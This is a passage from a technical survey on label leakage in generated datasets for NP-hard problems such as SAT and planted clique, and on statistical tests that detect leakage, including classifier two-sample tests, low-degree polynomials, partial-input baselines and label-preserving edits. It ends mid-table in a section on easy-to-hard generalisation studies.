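An algorithm is *efficient* here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" instance has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a certificate.

The class *coNP* consists of the problems in which every "no" instance has a certificate. If SAT were in coNP, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind, which would make NP and coNP different classes. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient solver for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

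The argument has four premises:

1. The original problem is NP-hard.
2. The generator is efficient, including the work of finding the label.
3. The label is always correct.
4. NP and coNP are different.

A generator turns random bits into an instance and a label. Anyone who has the bits behind an instance can rerun the generator on them and check that it outputs the same instance and label. This check is fast because the generator is fast, and it proves the label because the generator's labels are always correct. The bits are therefore a certificate for "no" instances as well as "yes" instances, so labelling this generator's output belongs to both NP and coNP.

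In a naively planted formula, for example, the bits determine the planted assignment. In an unsatisfiable formula from Gal and colleagues' generator, they determine which three variables appear in the eight contradictory clauses.

The proof only requires that the certificate exist, so it doesn't give solvers a shortcut. A solver sees the formula but not the bits, and if there are several hundred bits, it can't find them by trying every combination.

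The last step shows that the labelling task isn't NP-hard. Suppose an efficient program could translate every formula into an instance from the generator with the same answer. An unsatisfiable formula would become a "no" instance, and the random bits the generator used to make that instance would prove that the answer is "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate, which contradicts premise 4.

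In some cases the easier task is trivial. Yehuda and colleagues imagine a generator for clique problems that outputs only planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Such graphs cannot contain a clique of five vertices, so a solver needs to check only groups of up to four. A generator that runs an exact solver for a limited time and discards every unfinished instance has a similar flaw, because everything it outputs is easy for that solver.

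A generator that runs an exact solver to completion is not efficient, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Yehuda and colleagues do apply their result to generators that rewrite seeds labelled by a slow solver. Applying it this way works if the list of seeds is fixed, because the checking program can then contain the list and its labels.

### Instances that no efficient generator can label

A similar argument shows that no efficient generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct label. Sanchis's *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990) implies that no efficient method can construct every unsatisfiable SAT formula unless NP equals coNP. Yehuda and colleagues apply this result to generators of labelled training data and extend it to all NP-hard problems.

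Naive planting can produce every satisfiable formula, so the instances missing from a SAT generator can all be unsatisfiable. The theorem doesn't show how many are missing, and they could be a tiny share of all formulas or most of those a researcher cares about. It also describes what happens as instances grow without limit, so it has no direct consequence for a benchmark of 40-variable formulas.

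Test sets can still be useful when their coverage is incomplete. *Generating hard and diverse test sets for NP-hard graph problems* (1995) presents efficient generators for several graph problems, designed to produce provably diverse instances with known answers.

### Which reductions the argument covers

The proof above translates one formula into one instance, which is called a *many-one* or Karp reduction. A *Turing* or Cook reduction is more flexible because it can call a solver many times and combine the answers. Yehuda and colleagues state their result without distinguishing the two, but the proof doesn't work for Turing reductions.

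The reason is that labelling a generator's output is a *promise problem*. The solver must be correct only on instances the generator produces, and may answer anything on others. A Turing reduction can query instances that the generator never produces, and no random bits certify the answers to those queries.

Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, show that this difference matters. In their example, the solver receives two formulas, exactly one of which is satisfiable, and has to say whether it is the first. Both answers have certificates, because a satisfying assignment for either formula settles the question. Yet a solver for this problem could also solve SAT:

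1. Make two copies of the formula, with the first variable set to false in one and true in the other.
2. Ask the solver which copy is satisfiable, and keep that copy.
3. Repeat this for each remaining variable, then check the resulting assignment.

If only one copy is satisfiable, the promise holds and the answer is right. If both are satisfiable, either choice works. If neither is, the final check correctly fails. A formula with 1,000 variables takes 1,000 questions. The problem is therefore NP-hard under Turing reductions, even though both answers have certificates. Goldreich (2005) notes in *On Promise Problems* that the existence of such a problem does not seem to imply NP = coNP.

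This example doesn't refute the claim about generators, because its promise is harder to verify. Checking that a pair is valid requires knowing that one of the formulas is unsatisfiable, while the promise for a generator's output can be checked from the random bits. Even and colleagues conjecture that a promise problem with certificates for the promise and for both answers is never NP-hard, even under Turing reductions.

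If the conjecture is true, the conclusion of Yehuda and colleagues holds for both kinds of reduction. But the conjecture is a stronger assumption than premise 4. According to Glaßer, Selman and Zhang (2005), in *Survey of Disjoint NP-Pairs and Relations to Propositional Proof Systems*, it implies that NP and coNP differ and that no public-key cryptosystem is NP-hard to crack. The result about coverage doesn't need the conjecture, because if a generator produced every instance, every instance would satisfy the promise.

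### Cheap instances can still be hard

A problem that isn't NP-hard can still be very difficult. One example is deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit. A list of the number's prime factors certifies either answer, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. A generator can multiply two large random primes and answer every such question about the product. No known algorithm for ordinary computers can do this efficiently from the product alone, and much of cryptography relies on no such algorithm existing.

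Even and colleagues put cracking public-key ciphers in the same class. They frame it as deciding whether a given number is at least as large as the hidden message. Someone who could always decide this could find a 1,000-bit message by binary search in about 1,000 steps.

Labels can leak even when the underlying problem is this hard. Suppose a designer picks the message and the comparison number independently and uniformly from the same range. A solver that answers "yes" whenever the comparison number is in the upper half of the range is right 75% of the time without looking at the encrypted message.

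The theorem also concerns yes-or-no labels, not the recovery of planted solutions. If a generator produces only satisfiable formulas, the label is always "yes", but finding a solution may still be hard. Yehuda and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to training methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning.

A generator can quickly make hard instances with known solutions if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on average. The generator picks a random input and computes the output, and the problem is to find any input that gives this output. By definition, efficient solvers will almost always fail. The generator can also write the computation as a SAT formula whose satisfying assignments encode the inputs that give the right output, so some quickly generated SAT formulas with planted solutions would also be hard on average.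 Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that no efficient algorithm solves SAT.

This doesn't guarantee solved instances for every problem and distribution. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) reports a proof by Watanabe that some search problems have no generator of solved instances that resemble a given distribution unless two exponential-time classes, RE and NE, are equal.

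### Hiding the label

A generator that needs little computation may also be able to hide the label. Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function that resembles a planted problem. Suppose a generator picks a hidden assignment to 1,000 variables and draws 3,000 small random groups of them. For each group, it publishes the result of applying a fixed yes-or-no rule to the hidden values. In "no" instances, it publishes random bits instead. The solver must decide whether any assignment reproduces all the published results.

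The labels are almost certain to be correct, because the expected number of assignments that match all 3,000 coin tosses is 2¹⁰⁰⁰/2³⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But the random bits behind the coin tosses don't prove that no assignment fits. Since an error is possible, premise 3 fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* gives evidence that this problem is hard if the rule is suitable. If the rule's result is unrelated to any three of its inputs but related to some four of them, efficient statistical algorithms, which use only averages over the published results, need on the order of a million groups to distinguish the two kinds of instance, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound doesn't cover algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, so the rule has to resist those as well.

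Something similar may work for SAT. Random formulas with five literals per clause and 30 clauses per variable are almost certainly unsatisfiable. With 200 variables, the expected number of solutions is about 3 × 10⁻²³. A designer can mix these random formulas with quietly planted ones that have the same number of clauses per variable. According to Krzakala and colleagues, belief propagation should detect the planting in large formulas of this type only above about 35 clauses per variable. Other methods might still distinguish the planted formulas from the random ones.

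### A problem whose first bit gives the answer

Yehuda and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which the first bit of almost every generated instance reveals the label. They start from a set of strings, L₁, that efficient programs almost never produce. An instance of their problem is a bit followed by a string. The question is whether the string is in L₁ if the bit is 0, or whether it is outside L₁ if the bit is 1.

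An efficient generator almost never produces strings in L₁, so the answer is nearly always "no" after a 0 and "yes" after a 1. A network could score almost 100% by reading that one bit, without learning anything about L₁.

L₁ is very artificial. Its construction runs through a list of all possible programs and collects strings they rarely produce, so it doesn't correspond to a problem anyone wants to solve. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many NP-hard problems show similar but milder effects.

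The published proof also has a gap, because it never shows that L₁ is NP-hard, and there is reason to doubt that it is, at least under many-one reductions. If an efficient program could translate each SAT formula into a string that belongs to L₁ exactly when the formula is satisfiable, a generator could plant a satisfiable formula and translate it, producing a member of L₁ every time. That is supposed to be almost impossible. This objection could fail if the translation shrank formulas drastically, but the example is not an established theorem.

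### Clues that come from the problem itself

Zhang and colleagues expect any dataset that isn't "adversarially constructed" to contain clues such as the number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem, because extra rules make a proof more likely. Suppose each random rule has a 2% chance of proving the query directly from the facts. At least one rule would then do so in about 18% of problems with 10 rules and about 80% of problems with 80 rules.

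This clue is unrelated to how much computation labelling takes. Forward chaining solves SimpleLogic efficiently, so Yehuda and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, and an efficient generator can produce every problem with its correct label. The same kind of clue appears when an exact solver labels random SAT formulas. Adding a clause can only remove solutions, so formulas with five clauses per variable are unsatisfiable more often than those with four.

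Suppose a generator draws each rule independently from the same distribution, whatever the number of rules, and chooses the facts and query separately. The share of "true" answers then cannot fall as the number of rules grows. Drawing 40 rules and then one more produces a 41-rule problem, and any query that was provable from the first 40 rules is still provable.

A generator that links the number of rules to other features can break this trend, for example by giving problems with many rules fewer facts. Balancing can also remove it, as Zhang and colleagues did for most of their data. Designers should therefore expect the clue by default, but it can be avoided.

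### What is proven and what a designer can avoid

| Effect | Status |
|---|---|
| An efficient generator cannot produce every instance with its correct label | Proven for NP-hard problems if NP and coNP differ; this is a gap in coverage, not necessarily a clue |
| A planted assignment leaves a bias in some group of literals | Proven if the assignment satisfies every clause; a solver may need too many clauses to use it |
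| Sizes and counts predict the label | Common; a designer can remove known clues by balancing or pairing |
| Efficient solvers can find the planted solution | Avoidable for some problems if one-way functions exist |
| Efficient solvers can guess the label better than chance | Avoidable for some problems under stronger assumptions, such as the security of Goldreich's function |

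## Which tests detect leakage?

Some tests search the instances for clues to the answer, while others measure how a solver's behavior changes when the instances change. Each test can find certain clues, but none can prove that there are no others.

### Comparing one statistic with the reference distribution

The simplest test takes a number that is easy to compute, such as a graph's edge count, and compares planted instances with the reference distribution:

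z = (value − reference average) / reference standard deviation.

In a coin-toss graph on 1,000 vertices, the edge count has a standard deviation of 353. Planting a clique of k vertices adds k(k − 1)/4 edges on average. A clique of 100 adds 2,475 edges, or 7 standard deviations, so the edge count of a single graph is enough to reveal it. A clique of 30 adds only 217.5 edges, or 0.6 standard deviations. If half the graphs contain a clique of that size, guessing which ones do from their edge counts is right only about 62% of the time.

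A designer can also average over many graphs, which multiplies the z-score by the square root of the number of graphs. With 66 graphs, the clique of 30 produces a z-score of 5, which clearly shows that the generator leaves a trace. A solver with a single graph can gain little from that trace, as the z-score for one graph shows.

A pass means only that this one statistic matches. In the camouflaged setting, clique members have edges to outsiders with probability 0.445, and outsiders have edges to each other with probability 0.506. For a clique of 100, the average edge count is the same as in a coin-toss graph, so the test finds nothing. A designer can run a second test on every set of three vertices, adding 1 to a total if the set has an odd number of edges and subtracting 1 if it has an even number. In a coin-toss graph, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of 12,891. Plain planting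 raises it by 12.5 standard deviations, and camouflaged planting raises it by about 17.

### Testing the label against one feature

Another simple test looks for features that predict the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use the standard formula

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of instances with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carries no information. Of the 2,322 SimpleLogic problems with 80 rules, 92.7% have the answer "true". With p₀ at 50%, the standard deviation is 1.04 percentage points and the z-score is about 41. Of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules, 49.9% have the answer "true", and the z-score is −0.2.

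The z-score also grows with the number of instances, so a large one doesn't always mean a useful clue. If a million instances share a feature and 50.5% of them have the answer "yes", the z-score is 10, but the feature improves the accuracy of a guess by only half a percentage point. A designer should look at the share as well as the z-score.

The test also can't distinguish a correlation introduced by the generator from one inherent in the problem. Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as one in which no single feature should give any information about the label, and argue that language understanding is one. Many generated problems aren't competency problems, because their size can affect the answer, as the number of rules does in SimpleLogic.

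Generating more data doesn't remove a bias of this kind. Gardner and colleagues model a person who sometimes rejects an instance that has a certain feature and the label "no", then draws a new one. If the person rejects such instances with probability r, the share of "yes" among instances with the feature becomes 1/(2 − r). For r = 10%, this is 52.6%, however large the dataset. Their model describes people who write examples, but an automatic filter that discards "no" instances more often would have the same effect.

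### Correcting for many tests

A designer who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the generator leaves no clues. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the designer would run each of the 20 tests at the 0.25% level.

Gardner and colleagues used this correction on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs written by people. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary at an overall significance level of 1%, which requires a z-score of about 5 for each word. Without the correction, about 280 words would have failed by chance.

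Many words still failed. By chance, a word would occur with each label 33% of the time. A word that appears 100 times fails if it occurs with one label about 57% of the time, while a word that appears 10,000 times fails at only 35.7%. Even such slight correlations can influence a network. When Gardner and colleagues gave a network trained on SNLI only a single word as input, words with high z-scores raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low z-scores did.

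Correcting for the number of tests makes weak clues harder to find. Testers can reduce this effect because new problems are easy to generate. They can search one batch for anything suspicious, then repeat only the suspicious tests on a new batch and correct for that smaller number.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

The tests above require someone to think of the right statistic. A classifier can search for one itself. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

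1. Collect equal numbers of planted and reference instances, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

If the two distributions are the same, accuracy on n test instances averages 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The z-score is therefore 2√n × (accuracy − 1/2). An accuracy of 51.5% on 10,000 instances gives a z-score of 3, and a score at least that high happens by chance about once in 740 tests.

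Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the approximate probability that the test detects a real difference:

Φ((ε√n − z*/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, and z* is the z-score required for significance (1.645 at the 5% level). A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% passes the threshold 64% of the time with 10,000 test instances and 99% of the time with 40,000.

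The two sets must differ only in how the generator made them. If one program writes the planted instances and another writes the reference instances, the classifier may learn to tell them apart by file format. Instances derived from the same seed should all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can match test instances to related training instances, and the formula for the standard deviation no longer holds.

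Measuring accuracy wastes some information. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises the method for splitting the data, which leaves only part of the sample for the final comparison, and for counting right and wrong answers, which is a coarse measure with low power. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead, so a confident prediction counts for more than an uncertain one. Splitting the data is less of a problem for a designer who can generate more.

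When the classifier succeeds, its most important features can show the designer what to fix. But it may fail where another method would succeed. The LSTM that Selsam and colleagues tried could not tell satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in their matched pairs, but NeuroSAT could. Most networks would probably also fail to separate large parity formulas from random ones, which Gaussian elimination does almost perfectly.

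### Comparing a cheap guess with the planted solution

Designers know the planted solution, so they can measure directly how much of it a simple method recovers. For a formula with n variables, they run a majority vote and count how many planted values it gets right. If the vote contains no information about the planted assignment, the count averages n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2:

z = (number right − n/2) / (√n/2).

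In a naively planted formula with 1,000 variables at the critical density, the vote gets about 700 values right, a z-score of 12.6. A very low count is also a sign of leakage, because a solver could reverse the vote. In a deceptive formula with q = 0.3 and density 5.5, for example, the vote gets only about 270 values right. A spectral method often can't distinguish an assignment from its opposite, so the designer uses whichever agrees more with the planted solution. By chance alone, the higher count averages about 513 out of 1,000.

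Even an ordinary random formula gives some information about its solutions, because every solution must make at least one literal true in each clause. A designer should also run the vote on random formulas that happen to be satisfiable and measure how well the result agrees with randomly drawn solutions to those formulas. Only agreement above that level comes from the planting.

In a graph with a planted clique of k vertices, the designer can count how many of the k highest-degree vertices belong to the clique. With 1,000 vertices and a clique of 50, about 19 do, compared with an average of 2.5 for 50 vertices chosen at random. The random count has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the z-score is about 11.

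A failed guess shows only that the method used doesn't recover the solution. For instance, the majority vote extracts no information from 2-hidden formulas, even though pairs of literals in them are strongly biased.

### Testing all low-degree polynomials at once

For some generators, a designer can calculate how well a whole class of tests would do without running them. The *low-degree method* represents a graph as a list of numbers, with +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge. The tests it covers are all the polynomials in these numbers up to some degree D. The edge count has degree 1, and the total over sets of three vertices described above has degree 3.

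Without the limit on the degree, the best polynomial would be the *likelihood ratio*, as *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) notes. This ratio is the probability of an instance under planting divided by its probability under the reference distribution. For a planted clique of k vertices, it equals the number of k-vertex cliques in the graph divided by the average number in coin-toss graphs. But nobody knows how to count such cliques efficiently.

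The low-degree method therefore looks for the best polynomial of degree at most D. The *advantage* is the largest value that any such polynomial f can reach for

(average of f if planted − reference average of f) / reference standard deviation of f.

Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives an explicit formula for the advantage, so the designer doesn't have to search through the polynomials. For each set of one to D vertex pairs in a graph, the formula multiplies the pairs' ±1 entries, averages the product over planted graphs, and squares that average. These squares add up to the square of the advantage. For a planted clique, the average for each set is the probability that every vertex in its pairs belongs to the clique.

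With 1,000 vertices, this gives:

| Highest degree | Advantage, clique of 20 | Advantage, clique of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.09 |

The first row matches the edge-count test. The last row shows that a clique of 30 shifts no polynomial of degree 3 or less by more than about 1.1 standard deviations. This limit applies to edges, triangles, and every other pattern of up to three edges, in any combination.

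Polynomials of higher degree cover more powerful methods. Suppose a planted structure produces an eigenvalue 40% larger than those of the noise in a table with 1,000 rows. Raised to the 22nd power, the planted eigenvalue is about 1,600 times as large as the others, enough to outweigh them all together. A polynomial of degree 22 in the table's entries can compute the sum of these powers. The required degree grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, n, so researchers usually want to rule out polynomials of degree somewhat above log n. Wein reports that this is possible for large graphs when the clique size grows more slowly than √n by a factor of some fixed power of n.

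### What the low-degree method can miss

A polynomial with a small advantage could still provide a useful test. If a few rare graphs give the polynomial enormous values, they inflate its standard deviation, but a suitable cut-off could still separate most planted graphs from most random ones. Wein calls ruling out such tests an important open problem. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) studies them for random graphs whose vertices all have the same degree, and treats their failure as stronger evidence of hardness than the failure of ordinary low-degree tests.

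Other algorithms may succeed where low-degree polynomials fail. For parity equations on 1,000 variables, Gaussian elimination needs only a little more than 1,000 equations to distinguish planted from random ones, while low-degree polynomials need on the order of 32,000. Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that such exceptions disappear if the planted instances are symmetric and contain some random noise, which normally makes Gaussian elimination fail.

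Holmgren and Wein (2020) refuted the original form of that conjecture in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, but suggested a repair. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version for somewhat slower algorithms. Mao (2026) then refuted the standard version for graphs and polynomial-time algorithms in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

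Mao's generator gives each vertex a hidden list of bits and computes every edge from the lists of its two endpoints. It chooses the lists so that any small group of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree well above log n. A program can still detect the planting by taking part of the graph's table, extending each column with products of its entries, and checking whether the extended columns are linearly independent. They almost always are in a random graph but not in a planted one, even after the generator replaces a small fixed share of the edges with new coin tosses. The test takes about as long as reading the graph.

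These graphs are artificial, and the result doesn't make ordinary planted cliques easier to find. Wein lists dozens of problems where the low-degree method agrees with the best known algorithms. But Mao's example shows that passing every low-degree test perfectly doesn't guarantee that the planting is hidden.

### Why detection does not give the solution

A method that recovers a planted clique can also detect one. In the argument Wein describes, the test runs the recovery method on a graph and labels the graph "planted" if the vertices returned form a clique of the right size. This works because a coin-toss graph almost never contains such a clique.

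Detecting a planted solution doesn't generally make it possible to find it, because a detector such as the edge count doesn't show where the solution is. Planted clique is an exception because researchers know how to turn a detector into a recovery method, but Wein stresses that this conversion is specific to planted clique. So a designer who finds a difference from the reference distribution still has to test whether a solver can use it to find the solution, unless the task asks only for a yes-or-no label.

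### Hiding part of the input

The tests so far show that clues exist, but not that a solver can learn them. A *partial-input baseline* does this by training a solver without information that it should need:

| Problem | What the designer hides | What the solver still sees |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Whether each literal is plain or negated | Which variables share clauses |
| SimpleLogic | The text of the problem | Numbers of facts and rules, rule lengths |
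| Picture puzzle | The grid | The answer options |
| Cipher | The ciphertext | The plaintext |

The designer compares the accuracy with the baseline accuracy from always giving the most common answer. The z-score formula is the same as for a single feature, with this baseline as p₀. If a picture puzzle has eight options that are correct equally often, p₀ is 12.5%. On 1,000 puzzles, the standard deviation is 1.05 percentage points, so an accuracy of 16% gives a z-score of 3.3.

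When a solver sees only part of a problem, a high score is strong evidence of leakage, as with the RAVEN answer options, but it doesn't show that a solver with the full input uses the same clue. A low score is weaker evidence that nothing leaks, because the solver may be too simple to find the clue, or the clue may appear only when the visible and hidden parts are combined.

### Changing the generator or balancing a feature

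A test with a second generator measures how much a solver depends on the first. The designer trains the solver on one generator and tests it on both. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ problems, the z-score of the difference is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 1,000 problems from each generator, the drop in accuracy from 95.5% to 57.3% on the hardest SimpleLogic problems would have a z-score of about 22, but its cause is harder to establish. Training another copy of the network on the second generator's problems helps to check whether they are too difficult. That copy reached 99.0%, so they were not too difficult for the network.

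The second generator should be written independently of the first. If both share code for choosing rules or ordering clauses, they may also share clues to the answer, and the solver will do well on both. But some clues, such as the number of rules in SimpleLogic, can appear in any natural generator.

To test for one such clue, the designer can balance it, retrain the network and compare the two networks, as Zhang and colleagues did.

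Another check takes less computation because it needs no new training. For each value of the feature, the designer measures accuracy separately on "true" and "false" problems, then averages the two to get balanced accuracy. Suppose a network gets 99% of the true problems with 80 rules right, but only 60% of the false ones. Because 92.7% of these problems are true, its ordinary accuracy is 96.2%, while its balanced accuracy is 79.5%. The gap suggests that the network may be relying on the number of rules, although false problems could also be harder for other reasons. Guessing from the number of rules alone doesn't raise balanced accuracy, but using other clues still can.

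### Editing instances without losing the label

A designer can also change an instance in a way that has a known effect on its label and see whether the solver follows. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, list three kinds of edit that preserve the label of a SAT formula:

- In a satisfiable formula, add or remove literals, as long as a known solution still makes at least one literal true in every clause.
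- In an unsatisfiable formula, remove literals, as long as no clause becomes empty. This only makes the clauses harder to satisfy.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, add or change clauses, as long as some group of clauses remains that no assignment can satisfy.

None of these edits requires running a solver on the new formula. Geisler and colleagues tested NeuroSAT and searched for the most damaging edits using the network's gradients, which show how its error responds to small changes. They compared these edits with random ones, in most cases allowing changes to 5% of a formula's literals.

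They also trained the network for ten more rounds with some edited formulas included. To check whether any gain came only from having more data, they trained another network on a 10% larger set. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Edited formulas in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unedited | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, random edits | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
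| 10–40 variables, targeted edits | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables, unedited | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, targeted edits | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |

Random edits barely changed accuracy, while targeted edits cut it by about 40 percentage points. On satisfiable formulas, changing 0.2% of the literals (one or two in a formula with 800) brought accuracy below 50%. Training on edited formulas helped only a little.

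Geisler and colleagues suggest that NeuroSAT's training data may have been too easy or contained clues, but they also say the network may lack the capacity to do better. The result on satisfiable formulas fits the limited-capacity explanation. Removing true literals can eliminate solutions, so a network that does search for solutions, but poorly, would also fail more often.

The errors on unsatisfiable formulas are harder to explain as failed search. Removing literals can't create a solution, yet the network misclassified about 30% of the formulas as satisfiable after such edits. NeuroSAT usually switches to "satisfiable" when it finds a solution, so something else must have triggered the switch here. It could be a clue from the training data or an error in the network's calculations.

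They also edited instances of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. If the best route is known, one can insert a new point Z between neighbours P and Q on the route, as long as the detour

distance(P, Z) + distance(Z, Q) − distance(P, Q)

is smaller than for any other pair of points. The new route is then the best one for the larger problem. Adding five points was enough to fool a network in most cases where a route of the required length existed.

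Edits aimed at a suspected clue are easier to interpret. Gal and colleagues' unsatisfiable formulas contain eight clauses with all the sign patterns on three variables. A designer can replace one of them, (a or b or c), with three clauses that use two new variables, y and z:

(a or b or y), (not y or c or z), (not y or c or not z).

The formula is still unsatisfiable, but it no longer contains the complete block of eight. As a control, the designer makes the same replacement in a filler clause. If accuracy falls much more after the change to the block than after the control, the network probably relied on the block.

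Each formula appears with and without the edit, so the designer can count how many of the network's answers change. If w answers become wrong and r become right, the z-score is (w − r)/√(w + r). If 60 become wrong and 30 become right, the z-score is 3.2, even though accuracy on 1,000 formulas falls by only three points. A network that passes this test may still use clues that the edit leaves in place.

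### Comparing running times with filtered random instances

For classical solvers, a designer can compare running times on planted instances with those on *filtered* random instances, which an exact solver has found to be satisfiable. The instances in both sets must have the same size and clause density. A few very slow runs can dominate an average, so medians or ranks are better.

One rank test takes every possible pair of a planted and a random instance and finds the share s in which the planted one is faster. Without a difference, s averages 1/2, and with m planted and n random instances,

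z = (s − 1/2) / √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)).

With 100 of each, the standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. If planted instances are solved faster in 65% of the pairs, the z-score is about 3.7.

The exact solver has to finish on every random instance it filters. If the designer discards instances on which it times out, the random set loses its hardest members and the planted instances look harder by comparison. The test therefore works only at sizes an exact solver can handle, and it also needs densities at which some random formulas still have solutions.

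Equal running times on planted and random formulas are evidence only about the solvers tested. Satz took about as long on naively planted formulas as on random ones, while zChaff was far faster on the planted ones. Difficulty alone doesn't rule out leakage either. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that formulas from their generator were among the most challenging in a US defence research programme on solvers inspired by quantum computing. Their difficulty makes them useful test cases, but it doesn't show that they are as hard as random formulas.

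### Why passing every test is not a proof

A test on a limited sample can miss a small effect. If a classifier gets exactly 50% of 10,000 test instances right, its true accuracy could still be about 50.8%. More instances reduce this uncertainty, but only for that classifier.

A generator's bias can also appear only in larger groups of literals than the tests examine. If the generator's distribution complexity is 5, tests on groups of up to four literals in a clause will miss the bias, no matter how many formulas the designer generates. Checking larger groups helps, but the number of groups of variables grows rapidly with group size.

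Some leaks are undetectable with statistical tests of any practical size. For example, formulas made from guessable seeds may pass every test above. To find this leak, someone has to look at how the designer runs the generator.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with cheap checks and leave those that require training a full solver until last:

1. Check the generator's code, file order, names and seeds, since a mistake there can reveal the whole answer.
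2. Calculate which groups of literals or edges show a bias, and the low-degree advantage if the generator is simple enough.
3. Compare simple statistics with the reference distribution, and test the label against sizes and counts. Confirm anything suspicious on a new batch.
4. Run majority votes, degree sorting and spectral methods, and compare their guesses with the planted solution.
5. Train classifiers to separate planted from reference instances, then train partial-input baselines to predict the answer.
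6. Compare the running times of several different solvers on planted and filtered random instances.
7. Train the intended solver and test it on a second generator and on edited instances. If it fails, balance the suspected feature and retrain.

After any change to the generator, the designer should repeat the tests from the beginning, because removing one clue can strengthen another.

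## What does leakage do to studies of generalisation from easy to hard problems?

Studies of easy-to-hard generalisation train a model on small or shallow problems and test it on larger or deeper ones. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in this to Sun and colleagues, who asked how models that learn only from answers people supply can come to solve problems harder than the ones people answered. Because people can't supply answers to the harder problems, these studies use generated problems with known answers for them.

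*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides a much-used collection of mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums. In a prefix-sum problem, the model takes a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Longer strings and larger mazes count as harder, while the chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how human players did on them. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) separates easy from hard Sudokus by the number of times a search has to backtrack, with a threshold of 38.

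These studies compare accuracy at the two ends as if only the difficulty had changed. But leakage can change with size too.

### How a leak grows or fades with size

The degree signal of a planted clique is an example. The table shows how many standard deviations the members' degrees stand out by for three ways of choosing the clique size. The figures in brackets give the share of members that can be found by sorting by degree.

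| Vertices | Clique is a tenth of the vertices | Clique is the square root of the number of vertices | Clique always has 30 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 (30%) | 0.9 (30%) | 2.9 (90%) |
| 1,000 | 3.1 (85%) | 1.0 (17%) | 0.9 (15%) |
| 10,000 | 10.0 (100%) | 1.0 (9%) | 0.3 (under 1%) |

If the planted clique always holds a tenth of the vertices, larger graphs are nominally harder, but sorting vertices by degree finds the clique much more easily in them. A network trained on 100-vertex graphs can learn to prefer vertices with high degrees, and this preference works better as the graphs grow. If the clique grows with the square root of the number of vertices, each member's degree stands out about equally at every size, but sorting finds a smaller share of the members in larger graphs because more vertices outside the clique have high degrees by chance. If the clique always has 30 members,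 their degrees stand out less as the graphs grow.

Labels can also become easier to guess as problems get larger. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of graph problems, reports that its baseline networks still performed fairly well on larger graphs, but cautions that average degree and connectivity also change with size. Suppose a generator draws each edge with probability 10% and asks whether a path joins two vertices. The average degree is 1.5 with 16 vertices and 12.7 with 128. Almost all the larger graphs are connected, so answering "yes" every time is nearly always right.

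### Two ways to misread the result

Suppose a model really solves a share s of the problems at some level of difficulty, and a shortcut gives it the right answer to a share c of the rest. Its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s)c.

The table applies this to four imaginary models.

| Model | Really solves, easy → hard | Shortcut works, easy → hard | Accuracy, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% → 80% | 50% → 50% | 90% → 90% |
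| B | 0% → 0% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| C | 0% → 0% | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% |
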